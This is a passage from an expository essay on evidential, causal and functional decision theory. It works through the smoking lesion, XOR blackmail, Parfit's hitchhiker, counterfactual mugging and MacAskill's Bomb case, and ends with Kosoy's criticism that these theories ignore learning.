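| Chance of the lesion | 50% | 1.2% |
| Chance of cancer | 50% | 2.2% |

If Ruth takes her probabilities from this table, EDT values smoking at $1,000 plus half of $1,000,000, or $501,000. It values not smoking at about $978,000, so it recommends that she abstain. CDT uses the overall chance of cancer, 10.8%, for both acts, so it values smoking at $893,000 and abstaining at $892,000.

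Most philosophers think Ruth should smoke. Abstaining can't change whether she has the lesion, and it would deprive her of something she enjoys. Her case resembles Nozick's example of a man who chose baseball because an academic career would have been a bad sign about his father. Two-boxers have treated abstaining as plainly irrational and argued by analogy that one-boxing is too, because it can't change what is already in the boxes.

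Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two problems differ in a way that even a follower of CDT would recognize. She would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examined her, but she would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, because even an early commitment would not affect whether she gets cancer. One can therefore think that Ruth should smoke without thinking that everyone should take both boxes. But a defender of EDT still has to explain how EDT could recommend both smoking and one-boxing.

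### Managing the news

Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent manages the news when she chooses an act because it would be good news to learn that she had done it, even though the act does nothing to cause what makes the news good. Weirich (2015), reviewing Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute as being about whether rational choice aims at good effects or good news.

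Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it. They point out that an evidentialist can defend her use of conditional probabilities without claiming any power over things like the lesion. She wants to know how well things will go if she performs an act, so she considers only the possibilities in which she performs it. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, accordingly recommends thinking about what decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

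Lewis also wrote that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". In one sense this is unfair. Suppose Ruth could take a pill that would convince her she was healthy. EDT wouldn't recommend it, because it evaluates taking the pill by her present credences, and she doesn't now believe that people who take it are any healthier. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed reserves the word "ostrich-like" for manipulating one's own beliefs directly like this, and they agree that EDT doesn't recommend it. But Lewis's complaint was that EDT gives weight to evidence an agent produces by her own act, even when she knows the act doesn't affect what it is evidence about.

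### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells argued that such evidence would not affect the choice of an evidentialist who knows her own beliefs and desires. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, Ruth can notice the urge before she decides. Philosophers call the urge a "tickle" and the argument the tickle defence.

To see how it works, suppose that everyone with the lesion has the urge, and so do 100 of the 900 people without it. Nine in ten of the people with the urge smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and nobody else smokes. These assumptions produce exactly the totals in the table above. But the 200 people with the urge divide like this:

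| People with the urge | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Have the lesion | 90 | 10 |
| Don't have the lesion | 90 | 10 |

Ruth feels the urge, so she belongs in this table. Half of the smokers and half of the abstainers in it have the lesion, so her chance of cancer is 50% whether or not she smokes. EDT now values smoking at $501,000 and abstaining at $500,000, and recommends smoking. The urge is evidence that she has the lesion, but once she knows she has the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence. The first calculation was wrong because it treated her as a random member of the population, even though she knew she had the urge.

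Ahmed's 2014 book gives a version of the defence that assumes the lesion affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that she knows enough about these for her choice to give no further evidence of what they are. He thinks realistic medical examples satisfy both assumptions.

The second premise is demanding when the stakes are this uneven. Having the lesion raises the chance of cancer by 98 percentage points, an average loss of $980,000. If smoking would still raise Ruth's credence that she has the lesion by a little over 0.1 percentage points, the bad news outweighs the $1,000 and EDT recommends abstaining. A change that small could easily occur, for example if she is unsure how strong her urge is and expects to learn from giving in to it that it was stronger than she thought.

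*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) says the defence fails if the agent lacks a model of herself good enough for introspection, or if she regards herself as one of a group of agents who make decisions in a similar way. A lesion might, for instance, make people reason like causal decision theorists without changing what they want. Ruth could then know all her desires and still learn something about whether she has the lesion from finding an argument for smoking persuasive.

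Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, think the smoking lesion is a poor objection to it. If everyone in Ruth's world followed EDT as in the first calculation, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation for her to worry about. Her probabilities are accurate only if other people choose differently from her, and she must not know that or her own desires. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

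Eells also applied his defence to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor worked from the agent's beliefs and desires, and she already knows them, then her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Richard Jeffrey reached the same verdict by requiring choices to be ratifiable. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, cites Lewis and Skyrms among the critics who thought such attempts to reconcile EDT with CDT failed, but notes that Simon Huttegger has since revived the project with a theory of deliberation.

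Ahmed uses the tickle defence for the lesion but still favors one-boxing, which seems the better combination for an evidentialist. A lesion would plausibly work through an urge, but in Newcomb's problem we are told only that the predictor is good at predicting people's choices. If it is just as accurate for people who know their own desires well, introspection does not remove the correlation between their choices and its predictions.

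### XOR blackmail

An honest, all-knowing predictor tells a smoker that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't. EDT recommends that she abstain, however well she knows her urges. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* uses this example to show that the tickle defence fails when the correlation is perfect.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) had already described a way to make money from this weakness. Philosophers now call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exactly one of the two". In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter if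 and only if either the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. The letter explains all of this. On LessWrong's page *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, because the predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything.

Suppose that the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor never makes a mistake. The homeowner's losses then depend on how she responds to letters of this kind:

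| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| She always pays | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She never pays | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

No letter comes in the top left cell, where both things are true, or in the bottom right, where neither is. A homeowner who always pays has an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $10,990. One who never pays has an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. Both have termites equally often, and willingness to pay affects only when the letter arrives. The payer loses an average of $990 more because she gets her letters when the house is sound and pays each time.

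Now suppose the homeowner receives a letter that she knows is truthful, so if she pays, there are no termites, and if she refuses, there are. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, and recommends paying. The 1% plays no part because the letter and her choice together imply whether there are termites. CDT recommends refusing, since paying doesn't remove termites.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right 90% of the time, whatever she does and whether or not there are termites, then the chance of termites given a letter is 0.11% if she pays and 8.3% if she refuses. Her expected cost is about $2,100 if she pays and about $83,300 if she refuses.

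EDT loses far more with other numbers. In Soares and Fallenstein's original example, an automated stock trader assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the message asks for $100 million. If the sender follows the same rule, a trader that always pays loses an average of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that never pays.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the tickle defence doesn't help the homeowner, because she has no hidden urge to discover. She wants to keep her house and her money, she knows she follows EDT, and given the letter, her choice is still evidence about the termites. They say ratification fails too, because she would pay even if she knew she was going to.

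A defender of evidential decision theory could try to separate the homeowner's decision from the payment. Suppose the predictor foresaw the decision, and she notices that she has decided to pay while the money is still in her hand. She can already conclude that the house is sound, so she would do better to keep the $1,000. If she has decided to refuse, she can conclude that there are termites, and paying won't get rid of them. Refusing now looks better either way. But this reply requires her to know more than her beliefs and desires. She must know the result of her deliberation before she acts on it, and she must be able to go against it without undermining the inference about the termites. If the letter is infallible about the payment itself, she can't, since any homeowner who gets the letter and keeps the money has termites.

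### Bad news without a predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a problem without a predictor. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has struck her. EDT therefore values taking the $100 at −$900 and recommends taking the $1.

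An evidentialist can reply that this result depends on the agent's strange starting belief. If she had begun by expecting to take the $100, taking the $1 would have been the sign of a cosmic ray, and EDT would have recommended the $100. The example therefore shows that an agent who follows EDT can get stuck taking the smaller sum, not that she generally will. Her low opinion of her own behavior makes the better act look dangerous, and her choice then confirms that opinion.

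Isaacs and Levinstein designed a case in which the agent needs to know only that he chooses consistently. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will release him unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, they flash a light that is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is also red. The captors erase his memory after the first round, so he can't tell which round he is in, but he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He has just seen a red light.

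If John is someone who doesn't pay, the light means that he will be tortured with probability 90%. If he is someone who pays, red lights are more common. In the second round, the light is red with probability 99% after tails and 19% after heads, instead of 90% and 10%. A red light is then weaker evidence of tails, and his credence that he will be tortured is only 86.7%. EDT recommends paying, provided that the difference is worth more to him than the money. (The figures come from a variant with bright and dim lights, which Isaacs and Levinstein use to avoid a dispute about how to reason when one doesn't know what time it is.)

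John gets only a less reliable warning for his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, so the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, which evidentialists use in Newcomb's problem, counts against EDT here. The tickle defence can't remove the correlation, because the colour of the second light depends on what John does, whatever he feels beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict. They also offer a version with twins for anyone who thinks memory loss is itself a failure of rationality.

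John's case is better evidence for Lewis's charge than the smoking lesion is. John uses all his evidence correctly and still buys a signal that he knows will be worse, whereas Ruth abstained only because she ignored something she could feel.

### Paying not to know

EDT can even recommend paying not to receive a signal. In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Isaacs and Levinstein discuss, the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box before the agent chooses, unless she pays them $1. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor will very probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she doesn't look, EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, which very probably contains $1,000,000, so she pays. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than John's case, because she is at least paying to prevent a later choice that she now thinks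 is bad.

In *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that such reversals reveal a fault in EDT. In his version of Newcomb's problem, box B contains $1, and box A contains $10 if a predictor with 90% accuracy expected Mary to take only A, and nothing otherwise. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes before she gets the money. When she types, EDT values taking A alone at $9 and taking both at $2. Once she has seen the contents, it values taking both at $1 more than taking A alone, whether A is full or empty. If she follows EDT, she therefore types A alone, knowing that she will later wish she had typed both.

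Arntzenius compares this to a customer who would pay 10 cents today to change a future order from orange juice to coffee, knowing that tomorrow she will pay another 10 cents to change it back. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. He admits that she could refuse the first trade, since she can foresee the second, but he still finds such a preference deeply worrying.

The reversal comes from EDT's use of conditional probability. A rational agent's credence in a state equals the credence she expects, on average, to have after learning something new, but this isn't generally true of her credence in a state *given an act*. Before Mary looks, her credence that A is full is 90% given that she takes only A and 10% given that she takes both. After she looks, the two are equal, whatever she saw. CDT uses her unconditional credence that A is full, so the values it assigns to her options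 don't shift in a direction she can foresee.

Arntzenius has another example, in which following EDT loses money on average. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet is worth $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. EDT therefore recommends betting on the Red Sox every time, and if she follows it, she loses an average of $0.70 a game. A follower of CDT bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $0.70 a game.

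Without the announcement, EDT would also recommend the Yankees. So Mary would pay up to $1.40 before each game for the predictor to keep quiet, and anyone who controlled the announcements could repeatedly charge her nearly that much.

Schwarz reports Ahmed's response that whether a loss is foreseeable depends on the agent's evidence when she chooses. Once Mary knows that she will win her bet, she should expect more from betting on the Red Sox, and the long-run record is no longer a guide to what she should do. Ahmed's book compares her to someone with dizzy spells who is deciding whether to have a medical check-up. Most people who have one may turn out to be ill, but this is no reason for her to stay away, because she already has better evidence about her own health. Ahmed also sees nothing wrong with one act being rational before new information arrives and another afterwards.

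Schwarz thinks this assumes what it should prove, because judging a rule by the average result among people with the same information at the moment of choice already applies EDT's standard. He would compare only people who face the same facts outside their control, and by that measure two-boxers do better than one-boxers. He admits he has no neutral argument for his measure either, and concludes that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

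Ahmed's reply defends each of Mary's bets on the Red Sox, but it doesn't make her payment for silence look any better. Before the announcement, Mary's own EDT calculation shows that the policy she is about to follow loses money on average. She knows that if she could ignore the predictor, she would keep both the $0.70 and the fee. CDT has a similar problem, since the buyer in the last section followed it and paid $0.20 on Monday to prevent his own purchase on Tuesday.

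### Which verdicts evidentialists can deny

Eells and Ahmed both deny that EDT tells Ruth not to smoke, because she has already learned the bad news from her urge. They disagree about Newcomb's problem. Eells denies that EDT recommends one-boxing, which protects the theory from Lewis's charge in that case but also gives up the million that attracts many people to it. Ahmed thinks one-boxing is right, and he accepts Mary's bets on the Red Sox for the same reason, which is that an agent's act should fit everything she knows when she chooses.

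By that reasoning, an evidentialist should also pay the predictor who writes about termites. Among homeowners who have received the letter, all of those who refuse to pay have termites and none of those who pay do. The critics' figures of $10,990 and $10,000 include homeowners who never received a letter, and she can reply that those homeowners are irrelevant now that she has received one. This reply is consistent but hard to believe, because people who reason this way have termites exactly as often as everyone else and are poorer by whatever they pay the predictor. Before any letter came, EDT itself would have recommended that she spend up to $990 to bind herself to refuse.

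## Problems where both theories seem to fail, and theories that choose whole policies

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A homeowner following CDT would not have paid the predictor, and a buyer following EDT would not have bought the seller's boxes. In some problems, though, both theories give the same advice, and it seems bad.

The best-known of these problems comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveler is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and pay it to the driver. Nothing can force her to keep the promise, but the driver is good at telling whether people mean what they say. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for the traveler as losing $1,000,000.

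Once the traveler has reached the city, CDT recommends keeping the money, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. EDT also recommends keeping it, because she knows she is safe. Refusing is therefore no evidence that she is still in the desert, and paying would only be evidence that she had lost $1,000. If she understands her theory, she can work this out before the driver stops. She then can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her to die.

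If the driver also recognizes 99% of sincere promises, the traveler's losses are:

| | Driver reads her correctly (99%) | Driver misreads her (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay in the city | Rescued, loses $1,000 | Left, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse in the city | Left, loses $1,000,000 | Rescued, loses nothing | $990,000 |

While she is in the desert, both theories would recommend spending up to $979,010 on a device that forced her to keep her promise to pay. Without the device, both recommend breaking the promise once she is safe.

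### The step that both theories share

EDT and CDT disagree about how to connect acts with states, but they treat observations the same way. EDT weights each state S by P(S | A, O) and CDT weights it by P(S | do(A), O), where A is the act and O is everything the agent has observed. In both theories, the agent first rules out every possibility in which she would have observed something else, then compares her acts using the possibilities that remain.

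For the traveler, the first step rules out dying in the desert, and the second compares having $1,000 with not having it. The travelers who would pay are the ones who usually reach the city, but neither step counts this in favor of paying.

This procedure is normally harmless, because what an agent observes doesn't usually depend on how she would respond to it. It does when a driver or predictor acts on a forecast of her response.

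### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A variant of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the second one contains $1 million before she chooses. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, put the million there if and only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw that both boxes were full.

Suppose she sees the million. CDT still recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that EDT does too, as do MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. EDT favored one-boxing in the original problem because it was evidence that the million was there. Now she can see the million, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

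An agent who always takes both boxes rarely finds the second one full, because the predictor usually foresees her choice and leaves that box empty. She averages $11,000. An agent who takes only the second box if it is full, and both if it is empty, averages $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a follower of either theory would commit to this second policy beforehand if she could.

Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, express EDT in a mathematical language of diagrams for probabilistic processes and conclude instead that it still recommends one box here. The difference seems to come from what they condition on. In their general rule, the agent asks which act she would most like to observe herself performing, and averages over whatever she might have seen before performing it. One-boxers have usually seen a million, so one-boxing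 has the higher expected payoff. If the rule also conditioned on seeing the full box, two-boxing would be better by $1,000.

Evidentialists usually evaluate an act by everything the agent knows when she chooses, as Ahmed did in defending Mary's bets on the Red Sox. By that standard the usual verdict is right, and Di Lavore and Román's rule is closer to a rule for deciding, before looking, how to respond.

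The wording of the predictor's rule also matters. If the predictor filled the second box for anyone it expected to take one box, an agent could make any prediction wrong by resolving to take one box if and only if the second was empty. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do if she saw the second box in a particular state, instead of what she eventually does.

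Yudkowsky and Soares argue that taking one box here is equivalent to paying the driver. In both cases, somebody provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if they predict that the agent will then give up $1,000. Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these choices differ because the visible money stands out in one story and the danger of death in the other, and because cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But the moral difference could be more than framing. If the traveler values keeping her word at more than $1,000, she has a different decision problem, and she should pay according to both theories.

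### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays gets nothing in return, unlike the traveler, who has been rescued, and the one-boxer, who leaves with a million. An honest, infallible predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if she would have paid $100 after tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks her for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains all this and asks for the money.

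Before the toss, the expected value of being someone who pays is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, while the expected value of being someone who refuses is zero. Both theories would therefore have recommended a binding promise to pay. After the coin lands tails, both recommend refusing, because the agent has already ruled out the outcome that pays $10,000, and handing over $100 can't make the coin have landed heads and isn't evidence that it did.

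Refusing to pay is easier to sympathize with here than in the city. The traveler is alive because she is someone who pays, but the agent who hands over $100 after tails knows that she will never benefit from it. Her only reason to pay is that the best plan she could have made before the toss included paying.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

One response is to drop a step that both theories share, which is to update on observations before evaluating acts. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's act for every observation she might make. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that was best by the credences she had before her observations, even when an observation seems to favor a different act. She pays the driver, leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box and hands over $100 after tails. Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind, updateless decision theory, in 2009.

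An updateless agent uses her observations to determine which part of her policy to carry out, but she judges the policy by the probabilities she held before she observed anything. In counterfactual mugging, then, paying is the better policy only if her original credence in heads was above about 1%.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose and which *Cheating Death in Damascus* also defends, adds a new way of connecting choices with the world. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two ideas. A theory can update on observations or not, and it can connect choices with the world by evidence, by physical causation or by the logical dependence that FDT uses. The six combinations give these verdicts:

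| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, million visible | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

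In the transparent problem, whether an agent takes one box depends only on whether its theory is updateless. Updateless CDT takes one box because the agent's policy is a cause of the prediction. It still defects against a copy, because physically changing one agent's policy would not change the other's.

### How functional decision theory works

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, in 2010. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, presents it and explains logical dependence with an example about calculators. Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, who have never had contact, each build a calculator and use it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Someone who doesn't know the product should be unsure whether its third digit is even. But if she knows that both machines work, and learns that the Chinese one shows an odd third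 digit, she should be sure that the Mayan one does too. Neither machine affects the other, and knowing exactly how both are built would not remove the connection. Altair represents this connection by adding the product itself to the causal diagram, with an arrow to each machine's output.

The agent's reasoning computes a function F from observations to acts, and FDT treats her decision as the output of F. Her copy computes the same function, and an accurate predictor has a representation of it. She considers what would happen if F had a different output and everything that depends on that output changed too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. FDT replaces CDT's P(S | do(A), O) with P(S | do(F(O) = A)), so the agent treats her observation as the input to F instead of conditioning on it.

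FDT recommends one box in Newcomb's problem, but it recommends that Ruth smoke, because a lesion doesn't compute F. It also recommends refusing the demand in the predictor's letter about termites, because a different output would change the circumstances in which the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

In the transparent problem, an FDT agent who sees the million compares two suppositions about F(full), what her decision function outputs when she sees a full second box. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if the second were empty.

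If F(full) is "one box", the predictor predicts this correctly with probability 99% and fills the box, and she takes $1,000,000. With probability 1% it predicts wrongly and leaves the box empty, and she then gets $1,000 × q on average. Her expected payoff is $990,000 + $10q.

If F(full) is "both boxes", the predictor leaves the second box empty with probability 99%, in which case she makes $1,000 × q on average. With probability 1% it wrongly fills the box and she takes $1,001,000. Her expected payoff is $10,010 + $990q.

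The first total is higher for every possible q, so she leaves the $1,000 behind. If q is 1, the totals are $990,010 and $11,000, the same averages as before. Strangely, when she considers taking both boxes, she mostly considers situations in which the second box is empty, even though she can see the million in it.

### The case for following the policy anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this partly by arguing that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. They acknowledge that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time. This seems reasonable for a causal theorist, since the agent can no longer influence the prediction once it has been made.

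They also argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent problem, just as she would pay not to be told what is in the opaque box, but an FDT agent wouldn't. The principle is disputed. I. J. Good gave a well-known proof in 1967 that an informed decision is always at least as good, in expectation, as an uninformed one, but Schwarz thinks its conclusion is clearly false.

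Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up with more utility. They remark that even a defender of CDT should be pleased if their daughter follows FDT, and that if CDT were the correct theory of rationality, it would be odd to have to hide it from her for her own good.

### Accepting a certain loss

MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most.

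His example is called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that she would take the right one. It made a mistake only once in every trillion trillion predictions. It left a note explaining that it had predicted "right" and so had put the bomb in the left box. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

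CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, but FDT recommends taking the left box, even though it contains the bomb. FDT reasons that if her decision function's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb in that box, and she would have saved $100. By this calculation, paying is better only if burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill finds FDT's recommendation much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

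A defender can reply that people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the transparent boxes, where people inclined to take both find the second one empty 99 times out of 100. A commenter on the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* compares Bomb to Parfit's hitchhiker, which he considers less contrived.

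That comparison is awkward for anyone who would pay the driver but not take the bomb. Once the traveler is in the city, she knows what paying and refusing would bring, so Guaranteed Payoffs implies that she should refuse. If she should pay, the principle is false, and the objection to taking the bomb needs another basis. The horror of the death alone isn't enough, because a more accurate predictor would offset it by making the death less likely.

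Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection with a case of blackmail. The agent can pay $1 to prevent a disclosure that would ruin her, and she is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again. Unlike in the termite case, paying would prevent the harm, so EDT and CDT both recommend it. FDT recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who expected her to refuse would probably have left her alone. Schwarz answers, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He calls FDT's advice insane, but admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

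He also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people already facing the blackmailer, or already looking at the million, those who follow CDT do better. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime would include this, but would still avoid FDT in a world where somebody punished FDT agents.

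Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a world is unfair. They claim only that FDT does best in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in that problem and not on how she reaches her decision. They concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, if someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the original will always be punished, even though the punishment depends only on her act.

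In another of Schwarz's cases, which involves no punishment, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and he leads a worse life than a follower of CDT would. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* replies that a simple expected value calculation favors having children. That may be true of the policy, since people whose fathers followed the opposite one mostly don't exist, but the man already exists, and having children won't affect whether he does.

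Schwarz would instead get the attractive results by changing what the agent cares about. Under CDT, someone who would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and someone who cares as much about her copy's prison sentence as about her own will stay silent. Such people would still take both boxes in the transparent problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like it practically never arise.

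According to *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment*, the debate has reached an impasse, and the way to resolve it is to read theories like FDT as being about commitment. This reading would remove much of the conflict over the traveler, since CDT already recommends that she commit herself while still in the desert. It would not settle what she should do if she reaches the city without having committed.

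### What counts as the same function

The objection from certain loss applies to any updateless theory, including updateless CDT. FDT has a further problem, because applying it requires knowing which things in the world depend on F. A predictor can be accurate without simulating anyone. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at where the agent comes from. This predictor doesn't compute the agent's function, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. Yet the reasons for taking one box don't seem to depend on the predictor's method. MacAskill reports Abram Demski's suggestion that FDT's defenders could accept this result, but he thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation.

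He also expects FDT's advice to change abruptly. The processes that could determine what is in the box can be arranged in a series, from one as simple as Ruth's lesion to a sophisticated predictor, each only slightly more complicated than the last. Somewhere in the series FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, although no single step seems important enough to justify the change. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence without eliminating it. This makes a sudden jump less likely, but it doesn't settle which processes count as models of the agent.

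MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning abroad, and the same function if it has the opposite meaning, but the interpretation changes nothing physical about either machine. Whether a predictor's simulation computes the agent's function could likewise depend on how somebody chooses to interpret its output, and FDT's advice would then depend on that choice too.

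Supposing that F has a different output also raises a difficulty. If F(full) is "one box", that is a mathematical truth, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows from it. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so supposing that F(full) is "both boxes" would imply both that the second box is empty and that it is full.

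Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but they consider the difficulty technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This offers only some reassurance, because nobody yet knows whether that conjecture is true, whereas an agent who has already worked out what F recommends must suppose something she knows to be false.

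Updateless EDT avoids this difficulty because it needs only the probability of each outcome given each policy. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT would still recommend taking the bomb.

An agent who chooses policies has to start with a model of the world, just as a follower of EDT or CDT does. FDT takes as given her probabilities and a diagram of what depends on what, including which other computations depend on her own. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out these dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn what she needs to know.

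## What both theories assume the agent already knows

In every problem so far, the description of the problem has supplied the agent's model of the world. The agent in Newcomb's problem believes that the predictor is right 99% of the time because the description includes it, not because she found it out herself. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) makes this explicit in its account of the problem: "All aspects of the scenario are known to the agent." Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematics of learning agents, thinks that giving the agent her model in this way makes EDT and CDT poor models of agency.

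### Kosoy's criticism

Kosoy made the criticism in 2019, in the comments under Finnveden's blog post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, published that August. She wrote that decision theorists treat learning a model of the world and using it to choose an act as separate problems, ignore the first, and assume that the model has a particular form, such as a causal network. She thinks the two problems can't be separated, because the form of a model means something only if there is a method for learning models of that form. Abram Demski agreed with her on this, though he argued with her at length in the same thread about how a learning agent should behave.

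Kosoy values Newcomb-like problems because they reveal where formal theories of agency give silly answers. But in a later comment she called EDT and CDT "too toyish" to be the theories under test. She wrote that they ignore learning and assume that the agent already knows how the world works. They also assume that this knowledge comes in the form that suits the theory.

These charges are independent. A theory can allow for ignorance without allowing for learning, because an agent could be unsure how the world works and never become any surer. An agent could also learn a great deal from experience without ever acquiring the kind of belief that her theory requires.

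### The form of model that each theory needs

In another comment, Kosoy describes the form of model each theory uses. EDT uses a probability distribution, CDT uses a causal network whose arrows stand for physical causes, and FDT uses a network whose arrows can also stand for logical dependence. She objects that decision theorists adopt these forms without considering whether an agent could learn such a model, or whether experience would leave the model so ambiguous that some of their disputes have no answer.

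MacDermott and colleagues compare what the theories require with the data that could supply it. They use Pearl's ranking of models by the questions they can be used to answer. A model of the lowest rank gives only ordinary conditional probabilities, and a model of the next rank also gives probabilities under an intervention. EDT needs only a model of the lowest rank, while CDT and FDT need one of the next.

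| Theory | Form of the model | What the agent has to estimate | Data that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Probability distribution | Her utility, given that she performs the act | Records of what similar agents observed, did and received |
| CDT | Causal network | Her utility if somebody set her act from outside | A trial that assigns acts to similar agents at random |
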